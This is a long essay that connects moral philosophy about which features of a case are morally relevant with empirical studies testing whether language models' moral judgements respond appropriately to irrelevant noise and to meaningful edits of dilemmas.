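One shortcut for deciding which changes matter morally is to see which ones sway people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, edited dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule. They spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. They call all three kinds of edit morally relevant and cite psychological research showing that such changes shift human judgement. In their own survey of 132 people, support for breaking the rule rose by about 8 percentage points when the harm was spelled out, 11 when the suffering was vivid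 and 12 when someone close was involved.

If people's judgements shift when a feature of a case changes, that doesn't show that the feature deserved the weight they gave it. Hardly anyone takes the disease problem as proof that the word "saved" matters morally. Calling a feature morally relevant means claiming that a good judge would take it into account, whether or not most people do.

### What universalizability requires

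The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that people contradict themselves if they make different moral judgements about two situations while admitting that the situations share all their universal properties, meaning properties that we can describe without naming a particular person or place. He called this feature of moral judgements *universalizability*. The profile *Richard M Hare* gives the example of a promise. If it is wrong for me to break a certain promise to you, it is also wrong for you to break that promise to me when our roles are reversed and everything else is the same.

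Hare's test rules out exceptions that a person makes for himself simply because he is himself. But no two real situations match in every respect, so a useful rule has to cover situations that are alike in the *relevant* respects, and the test doesn't tell us which those are. A magistrate who fines red-haired drivers twice as much as others can pass it by applying his rule to every red-haired driver. Jonathan Dancy, a prominent critic of moral principles, gives a more ordinary example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Someone whose principle is "don't lie to your friends" can lie to strangers without inconsistency. We may object that he is not impartial, but that is a different complaint from inconsistency.

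Hare thought he could get further by asking the judge to imagine being in the position of each person affected and to reach a verdict he could accept in every position. The magistrate would probably give up his rule if he had to imagine paying the fine. According to *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992), Hare concluded that rational people must settle moral disputes as utilitarians do, by giving equal weight to everyone's interests and choosing whatever serves them best overall. Critics deny that this follows. Even if it did, a tester who relied on it would be using one disputed moral theory to decide what is relevant.

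Supervenience guarantees that an exact copy of a wrong act is also wrong, but it doesn't identify which features are morally relevant. A description complete enough to pick out exact copies would include the weather and the colour of the curtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that such descriptions don't count as moral principles, partly because they include irrelevant facts and explain nothing.

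### A feature can count for one act and against another

Dancy argues that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. He calls this *holism* about reasons. He begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue.

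Reasons for action seem to vary in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but someone protesting against an unjust law may do it partly because it is illegal. The fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it if the audience will enjoy it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. Dancy's example from ethics is wiping a torturer's brow while he works. The act is considerate, but Dancy thinks that is no reason to do it.

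On this view, a feature's relevance depends on the rest of the case. Rain is irrelevant to the flatmate's missed interview but relevant to a refused lift. A tester who finds weather irrelevant in a hundred stories still has to check whether it matters in the next one. Dancy allows people to infer from a feature's relevance in one case that it *might* matter in another, but not that it *must*.

Philosophers who think that principles fix what counts are called generalists, and they have several replies. One is that features like rain matter only because of something deeper, which always counts the same way. On this view, rain makes refusing a lift worse because the flatmate would get cold and wet, and causing or ignoring discomfort always counts against an act. W. D. Ross similarly distinguished basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, from duties that derive from them.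 Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argued that Dancy's examples all involve reasons that are not ultimate, and that it is hard to deny that causing an animal to suffer always counts against an act.

Generalists can also write the exceptions into the principle. A promise extracted by threats may be no reason to act, so the full principle covers only promises made freely, and generalists can add further exceptions as they find them. Dancy objects that this confuses a reason with a condition that allows something to be a reason. If I promised to help you move house, my promise is a reason to help. The absence of threats isn't a further reason, although my promise might not count if you had threatened me into making it.

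The distinction between a reason and a condition matters less to a tester than to a philosopher, since removing either can change the verdict. In the promise case, a tester who adds "after he had threatened to tell her employer" leaves the promise in place but changes how much moral weight it has.

The two sides are closer than they first seem. Generalists point out that holism is compatible with principles if rules govern how a consideration's force varies between cases. On one reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an act would make someone happier counts in its favour when the act is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise. Garrett Cullity, in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, takes a middle position, on which some considerations can switch between counting for and against an act and others never do. Richard Holton suggests that every moral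 truth might have a principle that explains it, even though no finite set of principles could explain them all.

Even generalists, who believe in moral principles, disagree about which considerations are basic, so they have not agreed on a complete list that a tester could use.

Generalists and particularists both accept that if two cases deserve different verdicts, there must be a relevant difference between them. They may disagree about what a judge has to say about that difference. As Dancy describes the options, a generalist might require her to state a principle that separates the cases. A particularist might require only a reason, and some would let her insist that there is a difference even if she can't identify it. This last standard is too lenient for a consistency test, since any change of verdict would pass.

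Requiring a reason is better but leaves room for special pleading, in which people invent exceptions that favour themselves. As Dancy concedes, there is always some difference to point to. A person who excuses his own lateness because it was raining should be ready to excuse someone else who is late for the same reason.

### Why one pair of cases isn't enough

A tester might change one feature of a case, hold everything else fixed and ask whether the verdict should change, rather than argue about principles. Philosophers also use this method. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each stand to gain from the death of a young cousin (details of the plot vary between retellings). Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to drown him too, but finds him unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought that Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing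 is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

Kagan (1988) objected to Rachels's inference in *The additive fallacy*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains. The inference works only if a relevant feature makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ in that feature alone. Kagan argued that this assumes each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and that an act's moral status is the total. He asked why the features should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or in some other way.

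Suppose, to use invented figures, that a cyclist scratches a parked car and that her blame is the cost of the damage multiplied by how far she could have avoided it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | £100 of damage | £300 of damage |
|---|---|---|
| A seizure made her swerve (0) | 0 | 0 |
| She was reading her phone (1) | 100 | 300 |

The cost of the damage affects blame in the phone cases, but a tester who compared only the two seizure cases would conclude that it has no effect. If each factor added a fixed amount to blame, either pair would have given the right answer.

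Kagan also noted that other pairs support the view that killing is worse than letting die. Frances Kamm's version of the trolley problem, with five people on each track, can serve as an example. If killing were no worse than letting die, the bystander could turn the trolley or leave it alone, but it seems clear that she must not turn it. If one pair were enough to settle the question, Rachels's and Kamm's pairs would prove contradictory conclusions.

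Others doubt that Rachels's two cases differ in only one feature. Scott Hill points out that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith never had the option of merely letting him die. Even a tester who edits a case carefully can change a second feature without noticing.

We can still treat moral judgement as weighing features. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, argues that reasons can go on a scale even if their weights depend on context. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, considers the suspicion that the question is one of bookkeeping, because we may always be able to assign the parts values that add up to the right total. For the cyclist, we could add an entry for "expensive damage while reading a phone". But if a feature's weight depends on context, or each combination needs an extra entry, a tester can't work out the feature's weight from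 one pair of cases. For example, a tester who finds that kinship makes no difference in a story about lending a lawnmower has learned little about whether it matters in a story about donating a kidney.

### Features that moral theories disagree about

Even with many pairs of cases, people who hold different theories will disagree about whether some features, such as kinship, matter morally. Sauter and Schirmer imagine a law-abiding citizen who wouldn't smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for her own child. The law and the illness are the same in both cases. A strict impartialist holds that the child's suffering matters exactly as much as the stranger's, so the verdict should be the same too. A defender of partiality thinks that a mother owes her child more than she owes a stranger, so smuggling the medicine for her child may be justified, or at least easier to forgive.

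The defender can point out that most people accept duties that depend on the history between particular people. Ross's basic duties include gratitude, which I owe to the person who helped me and not to whoever would benefit most from my thanks. Raising a child seems at least as good a basis for special duties as receiving help.

An impartialist can accept much of this in practice. Utilitarians often distinguish the principle that explains why acts are right from the rules people should follow day to day. Similarly, "buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but "hold a varied portfolio" is better advice. A rule that parents look after their own children first might well serve everyone's interests, since parents know what their children need. A rule letting parents smuggle medicine is much less obviously in everyone's interests. Impartialists and partialists may therefore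 agree about everyday care but disagree about smuggling.

They may also agree that kinship shouldn't count. Few people on either side would let a doctor give the last hospital bed to her son because he is her son.

Moral theories also disagree about whether doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think it is not, and nearly everyone else disagrees. Warren Quinn defended the distinction by arguing that if others were morally allowed to kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would not really be his. Jonathan Bennett thought that killing usually seems worse than letting someone die because it is usually easier to avoid, and that the difference disappears when the two are equally easy to avoid.

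Quinn's defence also implies that whether a change is morally relevant depends on what the tester asks. He thought that doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it, but that an unjustified killing need not be worse than an unjustified failure to save. He compared this with the right to keep people out of one's home. The police can override that right more easily than an ordinary citizen can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. On this view, replacing a killing with a letting die may change the answer to "Was he justified?" without changing the answer to "How badly did he behave?"

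Some philosophers suspect that the distinction between killing and failing to save is itself a product of framing. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, and a killing looks like a loss while a failure to save looks like a missed gain. Kamm answers with a case in which everybody faces a loss. Poisonous snakes are about to overrun a town, and a driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for an antidote. She will be too late unless she drives over a healthy man who is blocking the road, and it still seems wrong to kill him.

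Testers should be wary of treating "killed him" and "let him die" as two wordings of one event. Philosophers disagree about which applies when a doctor unplugs one patient's respirator to save five others. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in 2008 indicated that people's moral opinion of someone's behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. An editor who swaps the verbs may therefore be adding her own moral judgement to the case.

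### Three questions to ask of an edit

The definition of moral equivalence suggests three questions:

1. Does the edit change a stated fact?
2. Does it change what a reasonable reader infers?
3. Does that difference bear on the verdict under any moral view still in serious dispute?

If the answer to both of the first two questions is no, the verdict should stay the same. If either answer is yes, the answer to the third determines what to do. The difference should be ignored if it is relevant to the verdict under no serious view, and weighed if it is relevant under all of them. If the views disagree, the edit is disputed.

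A tester can use the third question without deciding whether impartialists are right about families. She still has to decide which views are serious, and that is also a moral judgement. The view that red-haired drivers deserve heavier fines is not serious, but other views will be harder to judge, and she should explain how she judged them.

Other people can help check whether a change to a case is morally irrelevant. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had a language model add irrelevant details to moral cases, including features that might matter in other circumstances, and asked two experts to review the results. After 30 cases, the two agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. But two experts who share a moral outlook could both be wrong, so a panel would ideally include people who disagree about kinship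 and about doing harm.

The researchers also accepted an edited case only if its ratio of moral to non-moral vocabulary had fallen. This check can't replace a reader's judgement, because "it was raining" contains no moral vocabulary but would still matter to someone who needed a lift.

Here is a dilemma to apply the questions to:

> Marta works in a pharmacy. One rainy evening after closing time, a stranger knocked on the door. He was in pain, had run out of his medicine and could not get more until morning, because no other pharmacy was open. Marta had six doses left, each reserved for a patient due to collect it at nine the next day. She gave him one without asking her manager. Five of the six patients got their dose on time, and the sixth had to wait until noon. Did Marta act wrongly?

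| Edit | Changes a stated fact? | Changes a reasonable inference? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo: "pharmcy" | No | No | Ignore. The intended word is obvious. |
| Synonym: "chemist's" for "pharmacy" | No | No | Ignore. Both words name the same kind of shop. |
| Word order: "Without asking her manager, she gave him one" | No | No | Ignore. The events and their sequence are the same. |
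| Weather: a dry evening | Yes | No, about anything that matters here | Ignore. The man's need and his alternatives are the same. |
| Point of view: Marta tells the story as "I" | No | Yes | Weigh, lightly. She may have left out something that counts against her. |
| Loss wording: "Exactly one of the six patients missed her nine o'clock dose and had to wait until noon, and the other five did not miss theirs" | No | Hardly | Ignore. Both versions account for all six patients. |
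| Vivid suffering: "He was bent double and could not finish a sentence" | Yes | Yes | Weigh. The pain is probably severe. |
| Relative: "her brother" for "a stranger" | Yes | Yes | Disputed. Theories disagree about what she owes him. |
| History: "She had done this twice before, and both times a patient had gone without" | Yes | Yes | Weigh. She knew what it could cost. |

These answers are specific to this dilemma and these edits. A typo that turned "six doses" into "sixty" would change a fact, and "stole" does not mean the same as "gave him one without asking". If another pharmacy had been open two miles away, the rain would have given Marta more reason to help.

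The change in point of view, like the wording of Nina's question about the loan, is only a weak hint. It counts as an edit to weigh because a nearly undecided reader might reasonably wonder what the manager would add.

The fact that the man is Marta's brother could count for her or against her. A defender of partiality may think that she had more reason to help him than to help a stranger. But she was also in charge of medicine that other people were relying on, and giving it to a relative looks like favouritism. Someone could therefore judge her more kindly as a sister and more harshly as a pharmacist, which is the kind of reversal that Dancy describes. An impartialist might set the family tie aside, or worry that it had clouded her judgement about who needed the dose most.

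Marta's history is more clearly relevant to how much we should blame her than to whether the act was wrong. A consequentialist could say that two earlier gifts don't change the results of this one. But even a consequentialist should accept that they are evidence of what she could foresee, so the edit still matters for most questions a tester would ask.

An edit marked as one to weigh doesn't have to change the verdict. Someone who thinks a pharmacist must never give away reserved medicine can consistently condemn Marta in every row of the table.

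### Vivid descriptions

Vivid suffering is the hardest row to classify in general, because a sentence can report how bad a harm is, stir the reader's feelings or, often, do both. Sauter and Schirmer instructed the model that wrote their edits to change only how prominent the details were, leaving the possible actions, the number of people and the core outcomes unchanged. One of their examples of a vivid detail is "terrified screams". If the original story says that a gang has taken hostages, the reader can already assume that the hostages are frightened, so the screams add little. If the story gave no reason to think that the victims were awake, the screams would add new information.

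How much a reader learns from a vivid detail depends on what they could already infer. Suppose a reader of Marta's story thinks the stranger's pain is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 9 out of 10, an average of 6. If the story then adds that he is bent double and can't finish a sentence, the reader can rule out 3, and the average rises to 7.5. If she thinks only pain above 7 justifies taking a reserved dose, she should now change her verdict. But if the original story had stated that his pain was 9, she would have learned almost nothing about its severity from the new detail, and she could not defend a change in the same way.

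She might still say that she hadn't fully understood what the number meant, and she would have a point. Rachels (1998), a different philosopher of that name, holds that a severely painful experience gives the person who has it evidence that it is bad in some way. A reader who has never had such pain lacks that evidence and may give too little weight to "9 out of 10". A good description could help correct this. Hare's method similarly requires a judge to imagine what it would be like to be each person affected, and a list of numbers gives little help with that.

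However, a reader who needs help imagining the stranger's pain also needs help imagining the position of the patient who waited until noon. Marta's edited story describes the stranger bent double but only counts the patient. Even if each statement is accurate, the reader gets a fuller picture of one side, as happens when the disease problem mentions only the lives saved. Sauter and Schirmer's vivid edits always describe the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. Readers who became more willing to break the rule may have understood that suffering better, or may just have heard more about one side. The 11-point shift in their survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

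The kind of detail also matters. A witness could observe that a man can't finish a sentence, and this is evidence of how much pain he was in. "His heart-rending agony" mainly expresses the narrator's reaction. When a tester invents the story, readers have to accept the facts she puts in it, but phrases like that leave them unsure what those facts are. When a narrator describes his own quarrel, readers may reasonably discount such phrases.

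An emotional response to a case isn't a fault in itself, since someone who feels nothing on learning that a stranger is in agony may well be missing a reason to help. The response becomes suspect when it follows the language rather than the harm, for example if a florid account of a mild headache moves a reader as much as a plain account of a kidney stone.

One remedy is to state the severity of every harm in both versions and to make the vivid version equally vivid about everyone affected. In Marta's case, for example, both versions could rate the stranger's pain as 9 out of 10 and the waiting patient's as 4, and the vivid one would describe the patient's morning as fully as the stranger's evening. A reader who still changed her verdict could say that the fuller descriptions helped her grasp how much worse 9 is than 4. That is a reasonable defence if the plain version left her undecided,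 but a much weaker one if she had called the answer obvious, because she would then have been sure of a comparison she hadn't yet understood.

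## Do language models tell relevant details from irrelevant ones?

A good reader of Marta's story ignores the weather and takes her history into account. Researchers use two kinds of test to check whether a language model does the same. In an *invariance test*, the tester makes an edit that should not change the answer. In a *sensitivity test*, the tester makes an edit that should change it, usually in a direction stated beforehand.

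Dilemmas written for such tests often leave out nearly everything that doesn't matter, which makes it easy to pick out what does. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) added morally irrelevant details to their cases and compared models' answers with people's. Four of the five researchers later cited the paper for the claims that models do well on plain cases and that recent work on their moral competence is pessimistic. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the worry that models have difficulty picking out what matters in a situation. Its own experiments give that worry some support, at least for small models.

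### Unrelated stories before a dilemma

Shaw and colleagues put a short story before each dilemma. They chose ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories from a database of everyday narratives that people had rated for mood, and rewrote them in the second person. In one of the unpleasant stories, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. In a neutral one, you brush out your hair after a party. The word "Later" then introduces the dilemma.

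The dilemmas came from MoralChoice, a collection of short cases with two possible actions each. In 687 of them one action is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver and not ignoring him. In the other 680, both actions break some moral rule. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each letter. Where one action kept a given rule and the other broke it, they calculated

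$$\text{score}=\frac{p(\text{keep the rule})}{p(\text{keep the rule})+p(\text{break the rule})}$$

A model that gives a probability of 0.6 to helping the victim and 0.2 to ignoring him, with the rest on other replies, scores 75%. The researchers ran every dilemma with the two options in both orders and averaged the results, so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't look like a moral preference. These are the average scores on the clear cases:

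| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion parameters, lost 29.7 points after unpleasant stories. The paper's abstract gives the drop as more than 30 points, which is the average over the different moral rules. But the model also lost 20.5 points after neutral stories and slightly more after pleasant ones. Most of the drop therefore came from adding any story at all, and the unpleasantness accounts for about 9 points. Qwen3-4B's results fit the researchers' hypothesis about mood better, because it lost 12 points after unpleasant stories and none after the others.

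GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, lost about one point. That is reassuring for a single answer, but its probability of breaking the rule rose sevenfold, from about 0.2% to 1.25%, which could matter in a system that makes many decisions.

GPT-4.1 was less steady when the question changed. The models judged 500 everyday actions as good, acceptable or wrong, with the story placed in the standing instructions that precede the question. GPT-4.1's average probability for "wrong" rose from 29.0% to 35.5% after neutral stories, but only to 32.8% after unpleasant ones. Qwen3-4B's rose from 11.9% to 33.1% after unpleasant stories.

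Shaw and colleagues' results on 250 posts from the Reddit forum only partly support their conclusion that unpleasant stories generally make models more disapproving of other people. Unpleasant stories raised the share of Gemma-3-4B's verdicts that blamed both sides from 0% to 7.1%. But they lowered the probability of blaming the narrator alone from 48.5% to 12.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 47.2% to 28.6% for Llama. Neutral stories again produced most of Qwen's change. It is hard to tell from this how mood affects verdicts. There is firmer evidence that small models' verdicts changed a lot in response to text unrelated to the case.

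### Was the story really irrelevant?

The researchers screened the stories by hand. They removed extreme events, such as the death of a relative, because these might excuse someone from her usual duties, and they removed stories with a moral lesson. They used "Later" to put some distance between the story and the dilemma. Even so, they say they can't guarantee that the stories are irrelevant for every purpose.

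One reason for doubt is the wording of the question, "Which of the following would you do?" A bad experience may be evidence of what a person *would* do even when it has no bearing on what she *should* do. Qwen3-4B showed signs of this reading when it was allowed to reason in writing before answering. In one case its reasoning discussed whether trouble with a messy roommate had left "the user" in a bad mood. A story can also seem relevant just because it is in the prompt. On Grice's account, listeners assume that a speaker keeps to the point, so when someone tells a story and continues with "Later", they may infer that the speaker thinks the story is connected to what follows.

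But these readings excuse very little. A bad mood doesn't make it right to ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and a reader who takes the question as a prediction has no reason to expect someone to behave worse after brushing her hair.

Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context had mixed results. With that instruction, Qwen3-4B lost 1.8 points after unpleasant stories, down from 12, but Llama-3.2-3B still lost 31. Written reasoning, which the researchers tried only on Qwen3-4B, reduced that model's loss after unpleasant stories from 7.4 points to 1.2 on a set of 50 dilemmas.

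All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Three of the four were also small by the standards of their time, so the dramatic figures are weak evidence about the systems most people use now.

### The same stories, a more hopeful result

In July 2026 Kilov and colleagues reused these 30 stories on newer models and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 dilemmas written by GPT-5.4. They cover a wide range of moral concerns, such as harm, cheating and betrayal, in settings from the family to relations with outsiders. Each model received each dilemma in a plain version and five noisy ones. Three of the noisy versions began with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story, one had irrelevant details worked into the text, and one followed an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot.

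The researchers asked the model to list every morally relevant feature of the case, not to give a verdict. They did this three times for each version and merged the three lists. For Marta's story, a list might include the stranger's pain, the patients' claim to their reserved doses and Marta's failure to ask the manager. If the noise is irrelevant, a good reader should list much the same features with and without it.

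They compared the lists with an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long row of numbers, here 4,096 of them, so that texts with similar meanings get similar rows. If we picture each row as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike the texts are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a list $A$ from the plain case and a list $B$ from the noisy one, the score is

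$$S(A\to B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{b\in B}\cos(a,b)$$

The formula matches each feature in $A$ with the most similar feature in $B$ and averages the similarity scores. The researchers also ran it from $B$ to $A$, since the lists can differ in length. If the noisy list repeated everything in the plain one and added "it was raining", the score from plain to noisy would be perfect, and only the score from noisy to plain would fall.

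Lists of moral features resemble one another even when the cases are unrelated, because they all mention things like duties, harms and fairness. To measure this resemblance, the researchers compared each model's answers to 500 pairs of unrelated dilemmas. The average similarity ranged from 0.57 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.69 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, and they used each model's average as its floor. This differs from a noise floor, which comes from repeating the same prompt. If a noisy version scored no higher than the floor, the score would not be evidence that the model was still tracking the same case.

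The eight models, released between February and April 2026, were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemma 4 31B, GLM 5.1, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Their average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, and every model scored at least about 0.16 above its floor under every kind of noise. To check that the measure could detect failure, the researchers also ran Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model from 2024, which scored at or below the average floor of 0.61 in several conditions. At least five of the eight main models now have successors, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

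### How much does a high similarity score prove?

A model can score well above the floor set by unrelated cases even if it drops the feature that decides the case. Suppose it lists eight features for the plain case, and seven of them reappear in the noisy list with a similarity of 0.9. The deciding feature is missing, and its closest match is an unrelated feature with a similarity of 0.6. The score is then (7 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 8, or about 0.86, compared with 0.9 if all eight had reappeared.

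Kilov and colleagues also don't report how two merged lists for the identical plain case score against each other. That ceiling is probably below 1, because models word their answers differently each time. If it is about 0.86, the noise had almost no effect, but if it is 0.95, the noise changed the lists noticeably.

The plain and noisy lists also differed significantly in their number of features for 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the noise mainly affected how finely the models divided up the same moral content. They concede that some of the changes in number could be moral changes that their measure is too coarse to detect.

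GPT-5.4 also wrote the irrelevant details, and an example in the paper shows how hard it is to write details with no moral relevance. Anika wants her family to pay an agency to look after its ageing members, and her father wants relatives to go on sharing the work as they have for three generations. In the noisy version, Anika "works as a nurse" and the family hears "a soft sigh from her mother". A nurse can probably judge better than most people whether an agency would care for the relatives well. Her family may also expect her to do more of the caregiving, which matters because she objects that the tradition puts pressure on the same women. The sigh may show that her mother is disappointed. A model that added either point to its list would lose marks for a reasonable inference. The two experts agreed that such additions were irrelevant, but they looked at only 30 of the 1,000 cases.

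### Features listed and choices made

The models' size and age, and whether they reasoned before answering, probably explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. The models with the largest shifts in Shaw and colleagues' clear cases had three or four billion parameters and had to answer with a single letter. Kilov and colleagues used much newer models, mostly far larger, and had them reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1's small losses on Shaw and colleagues' clear cases and Qwen3-4B's improvement when it reasoned both fit this explanation.

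The position of the story may matter too. The question in MORPH-1K refers to "the following story", which indicates that the text before the question isn't part of the case. In Shaw and colleagues' prompts, the drunk man grabs the sleeve of the same "you" who then has to choose.

The studies also measured different things, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might list the stranger's pain and the patients' claims in both versions of Marta's story, but give more weight to the pain in one version and to the claims in the other. MORPH-1K would score the two lists as identical.

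Data from Shaw and colleagues suggest that a model's explanations can stay much the same while its verdicts change. For the Reddit posts, they used a separate classifier to measure how far each explanation drew on five kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The scores typically moved by less than 2% whichever story came first, and the changes were generally not statistically significant. Yet the same stories had cut Qwen3-4B's probability of blaming the narrator by 36 points. The five categories are broad, so the classifier may have missed some changes in the explanations. Still, if a model keeps discussing the same moral features, that is weak evidence that its verdicts are stable. MORPH-1K gives good reason to think that the leading models of early 2026 could still identify the main moral features of a case amid noise, but much less reason to think that their verdicts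 would have stayed the same.

### Details that might deserve weight

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on an invariance test, so testers also need to see how it responds to edits that add details. Sauter and Schirmer ran such a test on 22 models with Contextual MoralChoice, a dataset they built from 302 of MoralChoice's harder dilemmas. Their edits spell out the consequences, make suffering vivid or involve relatives. Philosophers disagree about whether all of these should count, but the shifts in the models' answers are informative either way.

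They put every case to each model 60 times, using three question formats, both orders of the two options and ten repetitions. For each edit they then calculated the *contextual preference shift*:

$$\text{shift}=p(\text{break the rule}\mid\text{edited case})-p(\text{break the rule}\mid\text{original case})$$

If a model chooses to break the rule in 12 of 60 answers to the original case and 21 of 60 answers to the edited one, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.35, a shift of 0.15. The model's usual choice is the same in both cases, so this would not count as a flip. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 is a smaller shift, but it does count as a flip because the usual choice changes. The flip rate therefore depends on how close the original probability was to 0.5, as well as on the size of the shift.

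With the original wording, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it after the edits, typically by 5 to 15 points. Models that were firm about rules at the start shifted about as much as those that wavered. On average, spelling out the harm had the largest effect and kinship had the smallest.

People in their survey showed the opposite order, changing their judgements most for the kinship edit and least for the consequences edit. That contrast is uncertain, because chance alone could produce the 4-point gap between kinship and consequences. Each of the 132 people read one of the four versions of each of the 20 dilemmas, so each version got only about 33 answers if the versions were equally common. It is clearer that all three edits changed people's judgements.

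Sauter and Schirmer also asked whether a model that agrees with people about the original cases responds to the edits as people do. GPT-4o-mini matched the survey on 65% of the original cases, the best of the six models in their summary. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched it on only 35%, but its shifts followed people's more closely than GPT-4o-mini's did for consequences and for suffering. They conclude that a model can agree with people on fixed cases without agreeing about what should change the answer. This is plausible and a useful warning to anyone who validates a model on a fixed set of dilemmas, but the evidence is limited. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation between a model's shifts and people's has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 3 of the 18 correlations in the summary do.

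Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their paper has no control for morally irrelevant edits, so part of a 10-point shift might have occurred with any change to the text. Shaw and colleagues' results offer a rough comparison, since they also used the harder dilemmas from MoralChoice. Adding unpleasant, unrelated stories to those dilemmas made the four models between 1 and 5 points less likely to keep the rule. The shifts in Contextual MoralChoice are mostly larger, so they probably reflect more than the effect of changing the text. But the unrelated stories also pushed models towards breaking rules, so some of the effect of "terrified screams" may come from the grim language and not from what the screams imply about the hostages.

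Spelling out the harm may also tell the reader almost nothing new, as is sometimes true of vivid details. In the hostage dilemma, killing the gang's leader is the only way to save the hostages, and this kind of edit adds a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life". A reader who already understood that the hostages would otherwise die has little reason to change her mind. If that is typical, the edit that changed models' judgements most did little more than change the emphasis, and a model that kept its judgement was reasoning well.

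We therefore can't tell from the size of the shift alone whether models are improving. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer open models in the Llama and DeepSeek families shifted more. The main experiment ran with reasoning off, and turning it on made only a marginal difference. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

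Sauter and Schirmer also showed that a developer can adjust this sensitivity. In Llama-3.1-8B, they calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on edited and original cases. Subtracting that difference while the model was answering reduced its shifts, and adding it increased them, with a loss of one to three points on tests of general ability. The adjustment changes how strongly the model reacts to a kind of detail, such as kinship, but doesn't help it recognise when that detail matters. Kinship might matter for a mother with a sick child, but it shouldn't for a doctor deciding who gets the one free bed.

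### Small edits that change the meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 one-sentence descriptions of behaviour from earlier psychology experiments and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter. These edits often changed what happened in the story. They asked 374 people to rate either the originals or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four language models rate both sets ten times each.

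Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original versions, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones. The average human rating changed by 2.20 points between versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.18 for Llama-3.1-70B. The fourth model, Centaur, is that Llama model trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. Its average rating changed by 1.25 points, so the extra training hardly helped.

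The details matter here, because the edits vary a lot in what they do:

| Original | Edited version | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Ran on the course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "Rightfully" convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | Rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
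| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves | Before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Rescued an injured kitten from a tree | Rescued a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |
| Drove an hour out of their way for a friend | Drove a second out of their way | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

The marathon case is the clearest failure. GPT-4o-mini gave about the worst rating the scale allows to running on the course in order to win, which is what runners are supposed to do. It seems to have responded to the familiar sentence about cheating. Its rating of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners also barely moved, but people disagreed widely about that case, so their average is a weak standard.

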